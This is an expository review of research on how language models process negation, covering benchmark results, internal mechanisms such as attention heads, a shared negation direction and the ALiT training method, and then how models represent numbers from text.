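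The best-performing model was a RoBERTa-large trained further on 315,000 sentences from Wikipedia. It repeated the verb in about 8% of the negated items and 52% of the positive ones. Its error rate was almost 14% when the verb was its first guess and under 3% when the verb was a less likely guess. A BERT-large model with the same extra training had an error rate of almost 40% when the verb was its first guess.

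A model could get these items right by learning never to repeat a verb that follows "doesn't like to". Gubelmann and Handschuh checked for this by changing the person in the second sentence, as in "Unlike him, Cleopatra does like to ...". The RoBERTa models then repeated the verb about 86% of the time, as a reader would. In another test, the irrelevant sentence "Today is Tuesday and the Sun is shining" came between the two statements, and the best model's error rate rose to about 30%.

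This is good evidence that models of the BERT type do not simply ignore "not", and it fits Ettinger's result with natural sentences. It is also roughly what we would expect from a system that learns by predicting text. Writers often deny one thing in order to assert another, so the words after "doesn't like to draw" help predict what comes next. Writers almost never write "A robin is not a ...", and nearly any word could complete it.

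### Larger models and negated questions

Question answering should be a fairer test than completion, because a question has a right answer even if nobody would write it down. In 2022, the Inverse Scaling Prize offered money for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winners among 99 entries. One winner, NeQA, consisted of 300 ordinary multiple-choice questions with "not" added after "is". People agreed with the intended answers 98% of the time, so the questions were not too confusing to answer.

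In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) present a larger version of their NeQA dataset, with 1,718 questions. One item asks what pushing on a pedal isn't an example of, with the options "speed" and "force". Without the negation, the answer was "force", so "speed" is now correct. When given no examples or hints, larger models did worse in three of the four model families. In the fourth, a series of GPT-3 models with additional training on instructions, accuracy first fell with size and then rose.

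Zhang and colleagues explain both patterns by splitting the task into two skills. The first is knowing the answer to the original question, which improves steadily with size. The second is noticing the negation, which hardly improves at first and then improves quickly. Let a be a model's accuracy on the original questions, and n the proportion of negated questions in which it takes the negation into account. If the two are independent and there are two options, then

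accuracy on negated questions = n × a + (1 − n) × (1 − a)

The second term covers the questions where the model overlooks "not", so it is right only when it would have got the original question wrong. Here are some invented values:

| Model size | a | n | Accuracy on negated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| small | 0.55 | 0 | 0.45 |
| medium | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| large | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| very large | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.82 |

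The medium model is better than the small one at both skills but gets a lower score. A falling score therefore does not show that larger models understand negation less well.

Zhang and colleagues tested 100 questions, drawn from those where larger models clearly did better on the version without "not". This selection made the fall easier to see. Some questions are also odd. For "Child does not want?", the correct choice is "marriage" and the incorrect one is "love".

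In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) extended the curves with PaLM, a Google model with up to 540 billion parameters. On six of the 11 prize-winning tasks, including NeQA, performance now fell and then rose as model size increased. Without help, though, even the best PaLM model stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing on NeQA.

### Instructions to answer wrongly

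In *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) moved the negation from the question to the instruction. They replaced instructions such as "Generate the correct answer" with "Generate the incorrect answer" in nine datasets. Larger versions of GPT-3 and of OPT, a similar model family from Meta, did better on the original instructions and worse on the reversed ones. The average of the two scores stayed close to 50% throughout. A model that gives the same answer to both instructions would average 50%, because it is right under exactly one of them. The best method scored 31.3 points below three 13-year-olds who tried a sample of the items.

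InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, also did worse on the reversed instructions as model size increased. Training smaller OPT models on reversed instructions made them better at those but worse at the normal ones, so their average across both kinds again stayed near 50%.

Truong and colleagues viewed instruction training more favourably in *Language models are not naysayers* (2023). They tested GPT-Neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT on six sets of negation problems. According to the summary in Hasan, Greff and Grissom's *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), larger models were no more sensitive to negation than smaller ones, and sometimes less so, and only instruction training helped.

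The two findings may be compatible. Requests for incorrect answers are unusual, and instruction training mostly rewards correct answers. The training may therefore teach a model what "not" does in a question while making the model less likely to give a wrong answer when asked for one. If so, the tests with reversed instructions measure the understanding of negation less well than they seem to. Prohibitions are a more practical case. Hasan and colleagues also cite a 2026 audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under compound negation.

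### "Incorrect" and "not correct" in 2026

In their main experiment, Hasan and colleagues (July 2026) tested 29 models on inference, using 14,320 short prompts with words such as "probably", "might" and "must". In one prompt, the premise is that Savir must be at the party, and the question, which begins "Is it true that ...", is whether he will probably be there. The correct answer is "yes". The negated version begins "Is it false that ...", which changes the correct answer to "no". Other versions negate with a prefix ("Is it incorrect that ...?") or a separate word ("Is it not correct that ...?").

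Averaged over all the models, accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with "not". The gap was much larger for some of the strongest models. The table's last column shows what the accuracy with "not" would be if "yes" and "no" were swapped in the answer key. It is 100 minus the column before it, because these models almost always answered "yes" or "no".

| Model | Prefix | "Not" | "Not", with the key reversed |
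|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5% | 37.2% | 62.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 82.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6% | 13.7% | 86.3% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 69.5% | 44.6% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 66.6% | 26.3% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2% | 29.8% | 70.2% |

A model that was merely confused would score higher than 17.5% on yes-or-no questions, so Sonnet 4.6 usually gave the opposite of the expected answer. An obvious reason is the way English speakers answer negated questions. If someone asks "Is it not correct that Savir might be at the party?", a "yes" normally means that he might. The benchmark's answer key follows the literal reading and marks that "yes" as wrong. Hasan and colleagues mention the ambiguity and conclude that it confuses the models. But with the key reversed, as the last column shows, five of the seven models do at least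 as well with "not" as with the prefix, which suggests that most of them understood the question in the usual conversational way.

This can't be the whole explanation, because it fits Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss 120B poorly. Also, the 29 models averaged 56.5% on "Is it not probable that ...?" and 29.2% on "Does it not follow that ...?", although both questions have the same ambiguity.

The negated questions about invalid inferences have another problem. "Savir might be at the party" does not make it probable that he will be there, so the benchmark reasonably counts "no" as the correct answer to "Is it true that it is probable ...?" It also counts "yes" as correct for "Is it false that it is probable ...?", but someone who knows only that Savir might come has no grounds for that answer, since his coming could still be probable. A careful reader who answers "no" to both questions, meaning that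 neither conclusion follows, is marked wrong on half of them. Opus 4.7 scored 87.0% on the invalid inferences without negation and 24.8% on those with it, and Gemma 4 31B scored 98.0% and 37.2%. A faulty answer key may explain part of these drops.

The same doubt applies to the benchmark's main result. Hasan and colleagues calculate each model's accuracy separately for questions where "yes" is correct and questions where "no" is correct, and take the lower of the two. Only nine of the 29 models score above 50% on this measure. The small models, however, fail even without the negated questions. Qwen3 0.6B accepted 99.7% of the valid inferences and rejected only 3.0% of the invalid ones, so it answered "yes" to nearly everything, which is a serious failure of inference unrelated to negation.

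The fairest comparison is probably between "Is it true that ...?" and "Is it false that ...?", since neither wording invites agreement. Average accuracy across the 29 models was 71.0% for the first and 58.4% for the second. So negation still seems to have lowered accuracy in mid-2026, though by far less than the gaps in the table suggest. All these scores are for immediate answers. Hasan and colleagues switched off written reasoning where they could and used the lowest reasoning setting for gpt-oss.

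### Answers with written reasoning

Written reasoning made a large difference on NeQA. When Wei and colleagues showed PaLM one solved example, its largest version was little or no better than its smallest. When the example also included the steps leading to the answer, accuracy rose with every increase in size. Zhang and colleagues found the same in all four of their model families, using several worked examples. This makes sense if models fail mainly because they overlook "not" while retrieving a familiar fact. A model that writes out its steps can state that pushing on a pedal is an example of force, and then use that statement to rule out "force".

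Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) got less encouraging results from newer but much smaller models. In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, they asked four open models to detect hallucinations, meaning statements that contradict the facts or the given source. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to insert one "not" into each statement so that true statements became false and false ones true. After automatic and manual checks, 1,950 pairs remained. The table gives average accuracy on the largest part of the data, where guessing would score 50%. Each prompt included two solved examples.

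| Model | Original statements | With "not" | With "not" and written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.4% | 48.5% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.6% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.0% | 51.4% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 58.3% | 42.0% | 53.3% |

Only Qwen3 4B gained from writing out its reasoning, and that only brought it to about the level of guessing.

Without written reasoning, Mistral 7B rejected nearly all the negated statements, whether true or false. It correctly identified 578 of the 600 false ones as hallucinations, but accepted only 39 of the 600 true ones. Seo and colleagues interpret this as a failure to register how negation changes a statement.

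The way the statements were made may have contributed. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the original wrong answer is "The capital is Sydney". Inserting "not" gives "The capital is not Sydney", which is true but doesn't answer the question. A model may reject it for that reason rather than because it misreads "not". Written reasoning would not help with that, because the model could correctly conclude that the capital is not Sydney and still reject the statement as an answer.

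## How language models compute negation internally

A model may get a negated question wrong because it failed to register "not", or because it registered the word but gave more weight to something else. The answer alone does not show which happened, but researchers can find out by examining the numbers inside the model as it processes a sentence and altering some of them to see how the answer changes. Two 2026 studies did this in detail, and both found that models have a working process for "not" but that its effect on the answer is often too small.

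### When "not an amphibian" leads to "frog"

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put 162 questions into four templates each to make 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a ..." and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ...". Each pair has two possible answers, in this case "frog" and "dog", and a model is right if it gives the correct one the higher logit. The six models tested each had roughly 7 billion parameters and had only been pretrained, so anything they had learned about "not" came from predicting text.

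| Model | Positive prompts | Negated prompts | "Not" shifts scores the right way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% |
| Mistral | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% |

To see how the last two columns can differ so much, suppose that "frog" has a logit of 18 and "dog" has 10 after the positive prompt, and that they have 15 and 13 after the negated one. The lead of "frog" shrinks from 8 to 2, so it goes from being about 3,000 times as likely as "dog" to about 7 times as likely. Adding "not" shifts the logits in the right direction, but the wrong answer, "frog", is still more likely than "dog".

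The shift may be slightly exaggerated because the positive prompts contain "indeed", which could itself favour "frog". The accuracy figures may understate how well the models handle negation, because there are only a few well-known amphibians but hundreds of other animals. If a model gave "frog" 10% of its probability and divided the other 90% equally among 100 other animals, "dog" would get only 0.9% and the test would mark the model wrong. "Frog" would be its most likely answer, but nine in ten answers drawn from those probabilities would be right. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with several answers per prompt, and Llama's accuracy on negated prompts rose only to 54.6%. But they averaged the logits instead of adding the probabilities, so this does not fully remove the problem.

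Zhou and colleagues tested versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in pretraining and found that accuracy on negated prompts dropped steeply early on, then recovered and levelled off. Guessing could also explain an accuracy near 50%, but it would not produce such a drop, so the model probably learned to associate "amphibian" with "frog" before it learned to let "not" override the association.

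### Suppressing "gas" or constructing "solid"

Many factual predictions are close to a sum of separate contributions. In "The Colosseum is in the country of ...", both "Colosseum" and "country" make "Italy" more likely. "Not" can't contribute in this way. It goes with any concept, so on its own it favours no particular answer, which is the same property that makes it hard to learn from topical contexts. A model has to combine "not" with the word it negates, and Zhou and colleagues considered two ways it might do so:

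- Suppression: the model raises the scores of all animals and then lowers those of amphibians.
- Construction: the model builds a representation of "not an amphibian", which then raises the scores of suitable answers such as "dog" or "mammal".

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers. By layer 4, a simple classifier could detect almost perfectly from the vector at the negated word whether "not" came before it. Attention heads must therefore have carried the information about "not" to that word.

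Other heads then carry the result to the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. To find them, Zhou and colleagues let the last token attend only to itself and to the marker at the start of the text, which has no content, for a few layers at a time. About 80% of the last token's attention in Llama already goes to these two positions, so the change is fairly mild. Accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply when they restricted attention around layer 14.

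They next used the logit lens to examine these heads' output. This method converts a vector from the middle of a model directly into token scores, as if that vector were the model's final output. The heads' output favoured "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". This fits construction, since suppression alone would lower the score of "gas" without singling out "solid".

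In roughly layers 17 to 25, feed-forward components, which process each position separately, turn this output into specific answers. For a list of operating systems that are not open source, one feature in these layers raised the scores of "Windows" and ".exe". This last step has the least support, because Zhou and colleagues inspected about 20 prompts by hand and found interpretable features of this kind for only 8.

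Zhou and colleagues compared the two hypotheses on all the prompts by having another language model read the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring tokens at each layer from 10 to 18. This second model identified words related to "not Y" among the highest-scoring tokens in more than 80% of examples, and words related to Y among the lowest-scoring tokens in more than 30%. The researchers conclude that models use both methods, but use construction more.

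The comparison is less decisive than it appears from these percentages. An example counted as a match if one related word appeared in one layer, so each example had 90 chances to match. The standard for a match was loose; for example, the instructions to the annotating model gave "remaining" as evidence for "not biodegradable". Suppression is also harder to detect this way, because lowering the score of "frog" could change the answer without putting "frog" among the ten lowest-scoring tokens in the vocabulary. The examples are good evidence that construction occurs, but they do not show how much each method contributes to the answer.

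### Late attention heads that favour the associated word

In the same experiment, switching off attention a few layers later, around layer 17, made Llama better at negated prompts. Zhou and colleagues concluded that some attention heads there raise the score of the word associated with the concept in the prompt, such as "frog" for "amphibian", regardless of whether the prompt contains "not". They call these shortcut heads.

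Switching off attention at the last token from layer 17 to the end raised Llama's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. The other five models also improved, to between 64.2% and 68.7%. Accuracy on positive prompts barely changed, so the models did not need these late attention heads to produce "frog" when it was correct.

The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers tried many starting layers on the same 648 pairs and reported the best one. Even with the best layer, the intervention removed only about a third of Llama's errors. Shortcut heads therefore explain some of the failures. The rest must have another source, such as a weak representation of "not Y" or associations that earlier layers have already added.

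Instructions not to mention a word offer a looser parallel. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) found that such instructions could make the forbidden word more likely. Attention heads in early layers tended to lower the word's score, while some in the middle layers raised it. But the effect may have little to do with negation, because the instruction itself contains the forbidden word and models tend to repeat recent words.

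### Repeating "Madrid"

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, used a much larger and more varied set of questions. They added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions from six existing datasets about facts, reasoning and images. "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", and a question about a picture became "What is not the color of the clean shirt?" After checks, 105,048 examples remained.

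They then took the questions that a model had answered correctly without negation and measured how often adding negation changed its answer. "Madrid" is the right answer to the first question, so it is wrong for the second. They also checked whether the new answer was of the right kind, such as a city.

| Model | Correct without negation | Answer changed | New answer of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|
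| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 39.1% | 94.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 47.4% | 96.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 52.9% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 28.9% | 87.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 46.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% | 95.3% |

So even the best model repeated its original answer more than a third of the time. When the answers changed, they were sensible. For the question about Spain, the models nearly always named another city, although "a banana" would also have been a true answer. The older word vectors similarly ranked "wolf" above "screwdriver" as an alternative to "dog".

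Models were more likely to repeat an answer when they had been more confident in it, although the strength of this relationship varied between models. Each model also tended to give certain answers to negated questions. For example, if a model usually answers "Paris" when asked what is not the capital of a country, it will be right about Spain but wrong about France. Yoon and colleagues found that repetition was more common in cases like France, where the model's usual answer is wrong, in 42 of the 44 combinations of model and dataset they compared.

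### A shared direction for negation

Yoon and colleagues studied four models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, in cases where the negated question had produced a suitable new answer. To trace the effect of "not", they took the information passing between two parts of the prompt and replaced it with the matching information from the prompt without negation. If that route matters, the model's scores should move back towards the answer to the question without negation.

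The direct route from "not" to the last token moved the scores back by only 1.3%. An indirect route had larger effects. In layers 8 to 11, information about "not" reaches the words that describe what the question asks for, such as "the capital of". In layers 22 to 25, information from these and other words reaches the last token.

At that point, adding "not" changes the last token's vector in much the same way whatever the question is about, whether a capital or the colour of a shirt. For each pair of prompts, the researchers subtracted the vector without negation from the vector with negation. These differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to their overall mean.

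If this shared direction carries the negation, subtracting it should make the model answer as if "not" were absent. In Gemma 3 12B, subtracting it at layer 24 raised the share of such answers from 4.6% to 41.8%, and the smaller Gemma 3 4B gave a similar result. But the share rose only from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen3.5 9B and did not change in Llama 3.1 8B. Subtracting it at an earlier layer worked better in Llama, but still produced such answers in only about a fifth of cases. The evidence that one direction triggers negation is therefore good for Gemma and much weaker for the other models.

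Three changes follow in the later layers of Gemma 3 12B. Some attention heads that normally retrieve the answer from the word "Spain" pay less attention to that word. In successful cases, one such head's attention to the words that identify the answer fell from 36.3% to 8.6%. Other heads pay more attention to "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city. Finally, neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward components, raise the scores of particular alternatives, such as "Paris".

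These neurons tend to promote the same few candidates within a category, whichever answer the question excludes, which explains why the models often give the same answers. Doubling the effect of negation on 256 of these neurons sharply lowered the probability of the original answer, "Madrid", and slightly lowered that of the alternative. The alternative therefore became more likely relative to "Madrid" mainly because the probability of "Madrid" fell further.

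In failed cases, the same changes occurred but were smaller. The head that reduced its attention to 8.6% in successful cases reduced it only to 17.2% in failures. Yoon and colleagues infer that the correction is too weak to overcome the support for the original answer. When they doubled the neurons' changes in 606 failed cases, Gemma repeated its original answer in 58.6% of them, down from 100%, so a stronger correction can fix many failures. The researchers found no sign in any of the four models that the heads that retrieve the answer supported it more strongly in failures than in successes, so the link with confidence still lacks a full explanation.

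### Training a model to make larger corrections

Yoon and colleagues used this diagnosis to design a training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). It takes the change that negation already makes to a model's scores and enlarges it:

target score = original score + β × (negated score − original score)

When β is 1, the target is simply the model's own score for the negated question. Larger values exaggerate the change. The method chooses the smallest β, up to a limit of 20, for which an alternative leads the original answer by at least as much as the original answer used to lead its closest rival. Here is an example with invented scores:

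| | Original question | Negated question | Target with β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid | 20 | 17 | 11 |
| Paris | 14 | 15 | 17 |

"Madrid" originally leads "Paris" by 6, and in the target it trails by 6. If "Madrid" had started at 16, with the same changes under negation, β = 1 would have been enough to put "Paris" ahead by 15 to 13. More confident answers therefore get larger corrections. A second part of the training penalises the model for changing its answers to ordinary questions.

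The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on 14,951 pairs from PopQA, one of the six datasets. On new PopQA questions, the share of changed answers rose from 58.1% to 96.6%. The table shows results on the other five datasets, which the model had not trained on. Variety is the share of answers other than the most common one in each group of questions.

| Training | Answer changed | Right kind | Variety |
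|---|---|---|---|
| none | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| imitate a given alternative | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| make the original answer less likely | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| prefer an alternative to the original | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

The simpler methods changed at least as many answers, but imitation made the model repeat the same few answers, and the last two methods often produced answers of the wrong kind. ALiT largely avoided both problems, and the model's average score on four general tests fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%.

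ALiT helped less when the model's most probable alternative was the answer it had to avoid. In those cases, the share of changed answers rose from 34.2% to 40.2%, compared with 53.2% to 67.1% in the others. (Both final figures are lower than the overall results, so this comparison must use a different selection or weighting of questions.) ALiT enlarges an existing correction, so it cannot easily help when that correction points to the wrong answer.

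### Where the two accounts agree and differ

In both accounts, "not" first combines with the description it applies to ("amphibian" or "the capital of"), and the result reaches the last token in the middle layers. *How Language Models Compute Negation*, which examined factual statements in Gemma 3 and Qwen3, found the same order. It also found that later layers reduce attention to the subject of the statement, as Yoon and colleagues found for "Spain". These findings suggest that the models do not first work out "Madrid" and then reverse it at the end.

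The two studies differ on what a model produces internally from "not". Zhou and colleagues found words that depend on the negated concept, such as "solid" for "not gas". Yoon and colleagues found a general category and a default member of it, with little adjustment for the excluded answer. The difference may come from the prompts. Something that is not a gas is probably a solid or a liquid, so "not gas" suggests particular alternatives, but "not the capital of Spain" fits every city except one and suggests nothing more specific than "some other city".

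Zhou and colleagues attribute failures to separate heads that work against negation, whereas Yoon and colleagues attribute them to a correction that is too weak or favours the wrong candidate. These explanations could partly overlap. A head that still directs 17.2% of its attention to "Spain" continues to support "Madrid", so it behaves like a shortcut head.

One of Yoon and colleagues' tests limits how much this can explain. When they removed what five retrieval heads took from words such as "Spain" in failed cases, the model still gave the same answer 94.9% of the time. Zhou and colleagues had switched off all late attention at the last token, in different models that had not been post-trained. Applying both interventions to the same models and prompts would show whether one explanation covers both sets of failures.

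### Questions that look like mistakes

Hardly anyone asks "What is not the capital of Spain?", so a reader might reasonably suspect a slip and answer "Madrid". Theories of communication describe this as inference over a noisy channel. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) gives the basic formula, in which m is the message someone intended and u is the wording that arrived:

P(m | u) ∝ P(u | m) × P(m)

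Suppose 10,000 people want to know the capital of Spain for every person who wants a city that is not the capital. If one in 1,000 of them adds a stray "not" to the question, there will be ten mistaken questions for every sincere one, and a reader who answers "Madrid" will give people what they wanted ten times out of eleven. According to *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy-Channel Inference*, people should be less inclined to correct odd sentences when such sentences are common, as in a language game. A model that receives a single odd question has no sign that such questions are common.

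The checks on the questions do not settle this. Three of the researchers reviewed a sample of 240, and GPT-5.6 Luna reviewed all the questions, but its instructions were to "judge grammaticality, not naturalness". Yoon and colleagues did not collect people's answers to the negated questions, so there is no human score for comparison. People might well make mistakes on them too. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* (Rush, Rankin and White, 2016) lists negatively worded questions among the flaws that can make an exam harder than intended. *Prompt engineering for single-best-answer multiple-choice questions in licensing examinations* explains that the Korean medical licensing exam prohibits them for a similar reason.

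Yoon and colleagues also do not report whether GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.5 wrote out their reasoning before answering. Written reasoning greatly improved results on earlier sets of negated questions, so the rates of 48.0% and 60.3% for the two commercial models are weak evidence of how they would handle "not" in a clear request with time to reason.

Not all of these errors can be explained by the negation looking like a slip. Nobody writes "by no means" by accident, but the main results combine all four wordings, so they don't show whether models did better with that one. Some of Zhou and colleagues' prompts are also quite natural, such as "Here is a list of animals that are not amphibians:". The models they tested simply continue text, and no sensible writer would continue that list with "frog". For chatbots, a request such as "Name a city that is not the capital of Spain"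 would be a fairer test because it requires the same operation without looking like a mistake.

### One operation across topics and languages

If a model has a general operation for "not", researchers should be able to find it with one set of sentences and use it on others. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, tested this in six models. They took 150 pairs of English sentences, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" with and without "not", and for each model averaged the difference between its vectors for the two versions. While the model translated new sentences, they added this average to the sentences' vectors or subtracted it from them.

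Adding the English direction made positive sentences negative, and subtracting it made negative sentences positive. With source sentences in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, adding it worked in 48% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and language, and subtracting it in 77% to 99%. Random directions almost never had this effect. The test sentences used different verbs and adjectives from the sentences that supplied the direction, so the direction cannot simply encode particular topics. It also worked for Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian in the three models tested further. Subtracting a model's negation direction could turn "unwilling" into "want", although "unwilling" does not contain the word "not".

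Tariq, Cong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models* using made-up words, which have no associations for a model to rely on. They found a small set of features in Gemma 2 27B that responded to "no", "never", "fail" and "un-", and altering these features could reverse the model's logical conclusions. GPT-2 Small, a much older and smaller model, performed close to chance on such tasks.

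This is still less than a full grasp of negation. A model can translate "not" into another language without working out what is true. The direction also serves as a label for negated sentences, so adding it twice would only add more of the same label, whereas two logical negations cancel out. Models also have to determine which part of a sentence "not" applies to. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) could extract a reusable vector for the task of spotting negation words, but had more difficulty extracting one for identifying the words that are negated.

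These results are strong evidence against the idea that learning from text cannot produce an operation that works the same way for every topic. Most of the studies used models that had also been through post-training, but Zhou and colleagues' models had not, and "not" still shifted their scores in the right direction in at least 95% of pairs. Pretraining did not ensure that this operation decides the answer, because it also taught the models to associate "amphibian" with "frog" and "Spain" with "Madrid", and these associations add to the same scores. A logical operator would exclude "Madrid" however familiar the fact was. The operation in these models is largely independent of topic, but whether it succeeds depends on how strongly the topic suggests the wrong answer.

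## What language models learn about numbers from text

"Not" can appear with any subject, whereas particular numbers appear more often with some subjects than with others. No month has more than 31 days, most percentages are below 100, and "1987" is usually a year. A numeral means the same thing in all these settings, but "27" and "1987" appear near different words because the facts people write about involve some numbers more than others. The argument about topic-independent words therefore fails for numerals at its third step, which infers an even spread over topics from a constant meaning. A model might learn from the uneven spread only that 27 and 1987 differ, or it might also learn which is larger and by how much.

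### Which words follow which numbers

Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, analysed more than 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus. Smaller numbers were generally more common, with 1 making up 18.1% of all whole numbers and 2 another 10.8%, so a number's frequency is a rough clue to its size. Word order is another clue. *Spatial structure in the cultural ecosystem of number* found that in English books, the smaller number is more likely to come first in phrases such as "19 dogs and 32 cats".

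The neighbouring words carry more information. In *Exploring Numeracy in Word Embeddings*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2019) looked for the nouns directly following a number that best separate the numbers 1 to 10 from larger ones. For the small numbers, these included "percent", "p.m." and the names of months. For numbers above 500, they included "census", "film" and "election", probably because many of these numbers were years. "ZIP" stood out above 10,000 and "refugees" above 100,000.

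Numbers close in value should share most of their contexts. Both 14 and 15 can be an age, a date or a price, whereas 14 and 1987 have few uses in common. A model could therefore learn to represent 14 and 15 similarly even if its training text never stated that 15 comes after 14.

### Birds with four legs

The words around a numeral can also mislead a model. In *Birds have four legs?!*, Lin, Lee and colleagues (2020) removed the number word from 1,131 everyday facts, such as "A bird usually has two legs", and had models rank 12 candidates for the gap. The test, called NumerSense, also includes versions with an extra adjective, such as "round" before "wheels", for a total of 3,145 sentences. The table shows how often the correct word ranked first. The human scores come from a sample of 300 sentences.

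| | Original facts | With added versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 29.9% | 24.7% |
| BERT-large | 37.6% | 27.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | 45.9% | 35.7% |
| RoBERTa-large, trained on similar facts | 54.1% | 47.5% |
| people, without looking anything up | 89.7% | 88.3% |

BERT-large filled the blank in "a bird usually has ... legs" with "four". To find out why, Lin and colleagues replaced "bird" with 1,000 random words. On average, BERT-large gave "four" a probability of 39.3% and "two" 18.3%, so it strongly preferred "four" even without any information about the animal. Similarly, "amphibian" suggests "frog" to a language model even after "not".

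However, NumerSense mostly tests facts about the world. Someone who understands "two" and "eight" may not know how many legs a spider has. The models are also old and small, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

### Size and order in older word vectors

A more direct test is to examine the vectors of the numerals. Naik and colleagues did this for 11 published sets of word vectors, using cosine similarity and 2,260 numbers.

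| Test | Random vectors | Published vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 is closer to 4 than to any other number | 0.04% | 3% to 18% |
| 3 is closer to 4 than to 5 | 50% | 52% to 63% |
| 3 is closer to 4 than to 1,000,000 | 49% | 82% to 96% |

They concluded, reasonably, that the vectors capture size only approximately. But even 3% on the strictest test is far above chance, so the vectors do contain information about order.

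The vectors did much worse at matching digits to words. A digit such as "3" was closer to "three" than to "four" in only 48% to 59% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Writers usually use digits in scores, dates and tables, and words in stories. Here the distributional method separates expressions that mean the same thing, which is the opposite of the error the topic-independence argument predicts.

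In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained small networks, called probes, to extract information about numbers from their vectors, because cosine similarity can miss small differences. They trained one probe to pick the largest of five numbers of similar size and another to output a number's value. They trained each probe on 80% of the numbers in a range and tested it on the rest. In a separate test, they trained probes on numbers up to 150 and tested them on slightly larger ones.

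| Vectors | Largest of five (0–99) | Largest of five (0–999) | Typical error in value (0–999) | Largest of five (151–160) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 16% | 23% | 293 | 17% |
| word2vec | 90% | 78% | 19 | 14% |
| GloVe | 90% | 78% | 14 | 19% |
| BERT | 95% | 62% | 29 | 35% |
| ELMo | 98% | 88% | 13 | 65% |
| untrained network that reads characters | 97% | 87% | 10 | 80% |

The network in the last row had learned nothing from text, but it did about as well as ELMo because both take characters as input, and the digits of "731" already reveal its size. ELMo's score is therefore weak evidence about what models learn from word distributions. Word2vec and GloVe are a better test because they treat "731" as an indivisible symbol, so whatever their vectors contain about its size must come from its contexts.

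In the last column, both fell to the level of guessing. But their vectors for 151 to 160 came from the same text as the vectors for smaller numbers, and probes trained on the whole range up to 999 could use them. The rule that the probe had learned for reading the vectors failed to extend to these numbers, as one would expect if the vectors do not lie along a straight line.

### How circles can encode a number

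Several groups of researchers have found that language models represent numbers with waves, or equivalently with positions on circles. On a circle of period T, counting up by T brings one back to the start, so the number n has the coordinates

(cos(360° × n/T), sin(360° × n/T))

On a circle of period 10, the number 27 is at 7/10 of a turn, or 252°. On a circle of period 100, it is at 27/100 of a turn, or 97.2°. Here are its positions alongside those of three other numbers:

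| Circle | 27 | 28 | 37 | 127 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| period 10 | 252° | 288° | 252° | 252° |
| period 100 | 97.2° | 100.8° | 133.2° | 97.2° |
| period 1,000 | 9.7° | 10.1° | 13.3° | 45.7° |

The period-10 circle gives the last digit, 7, but cannot separate 27 from 37 or 127. The period-100 circle separates 27 from 37, but 27 and 28 are only 3.6° apart on it, so a little noise would confuse them. On the period-10 circle they are 36° apart. Together, the period-100 circle gives the approximate position and the period-10 circle gives the exact digit, much like the hour and minute hands of a clock. Telling 27 from 127 requires a third circle. Circles also suit arithmetic, because turning a point by the right angle adds to the number.

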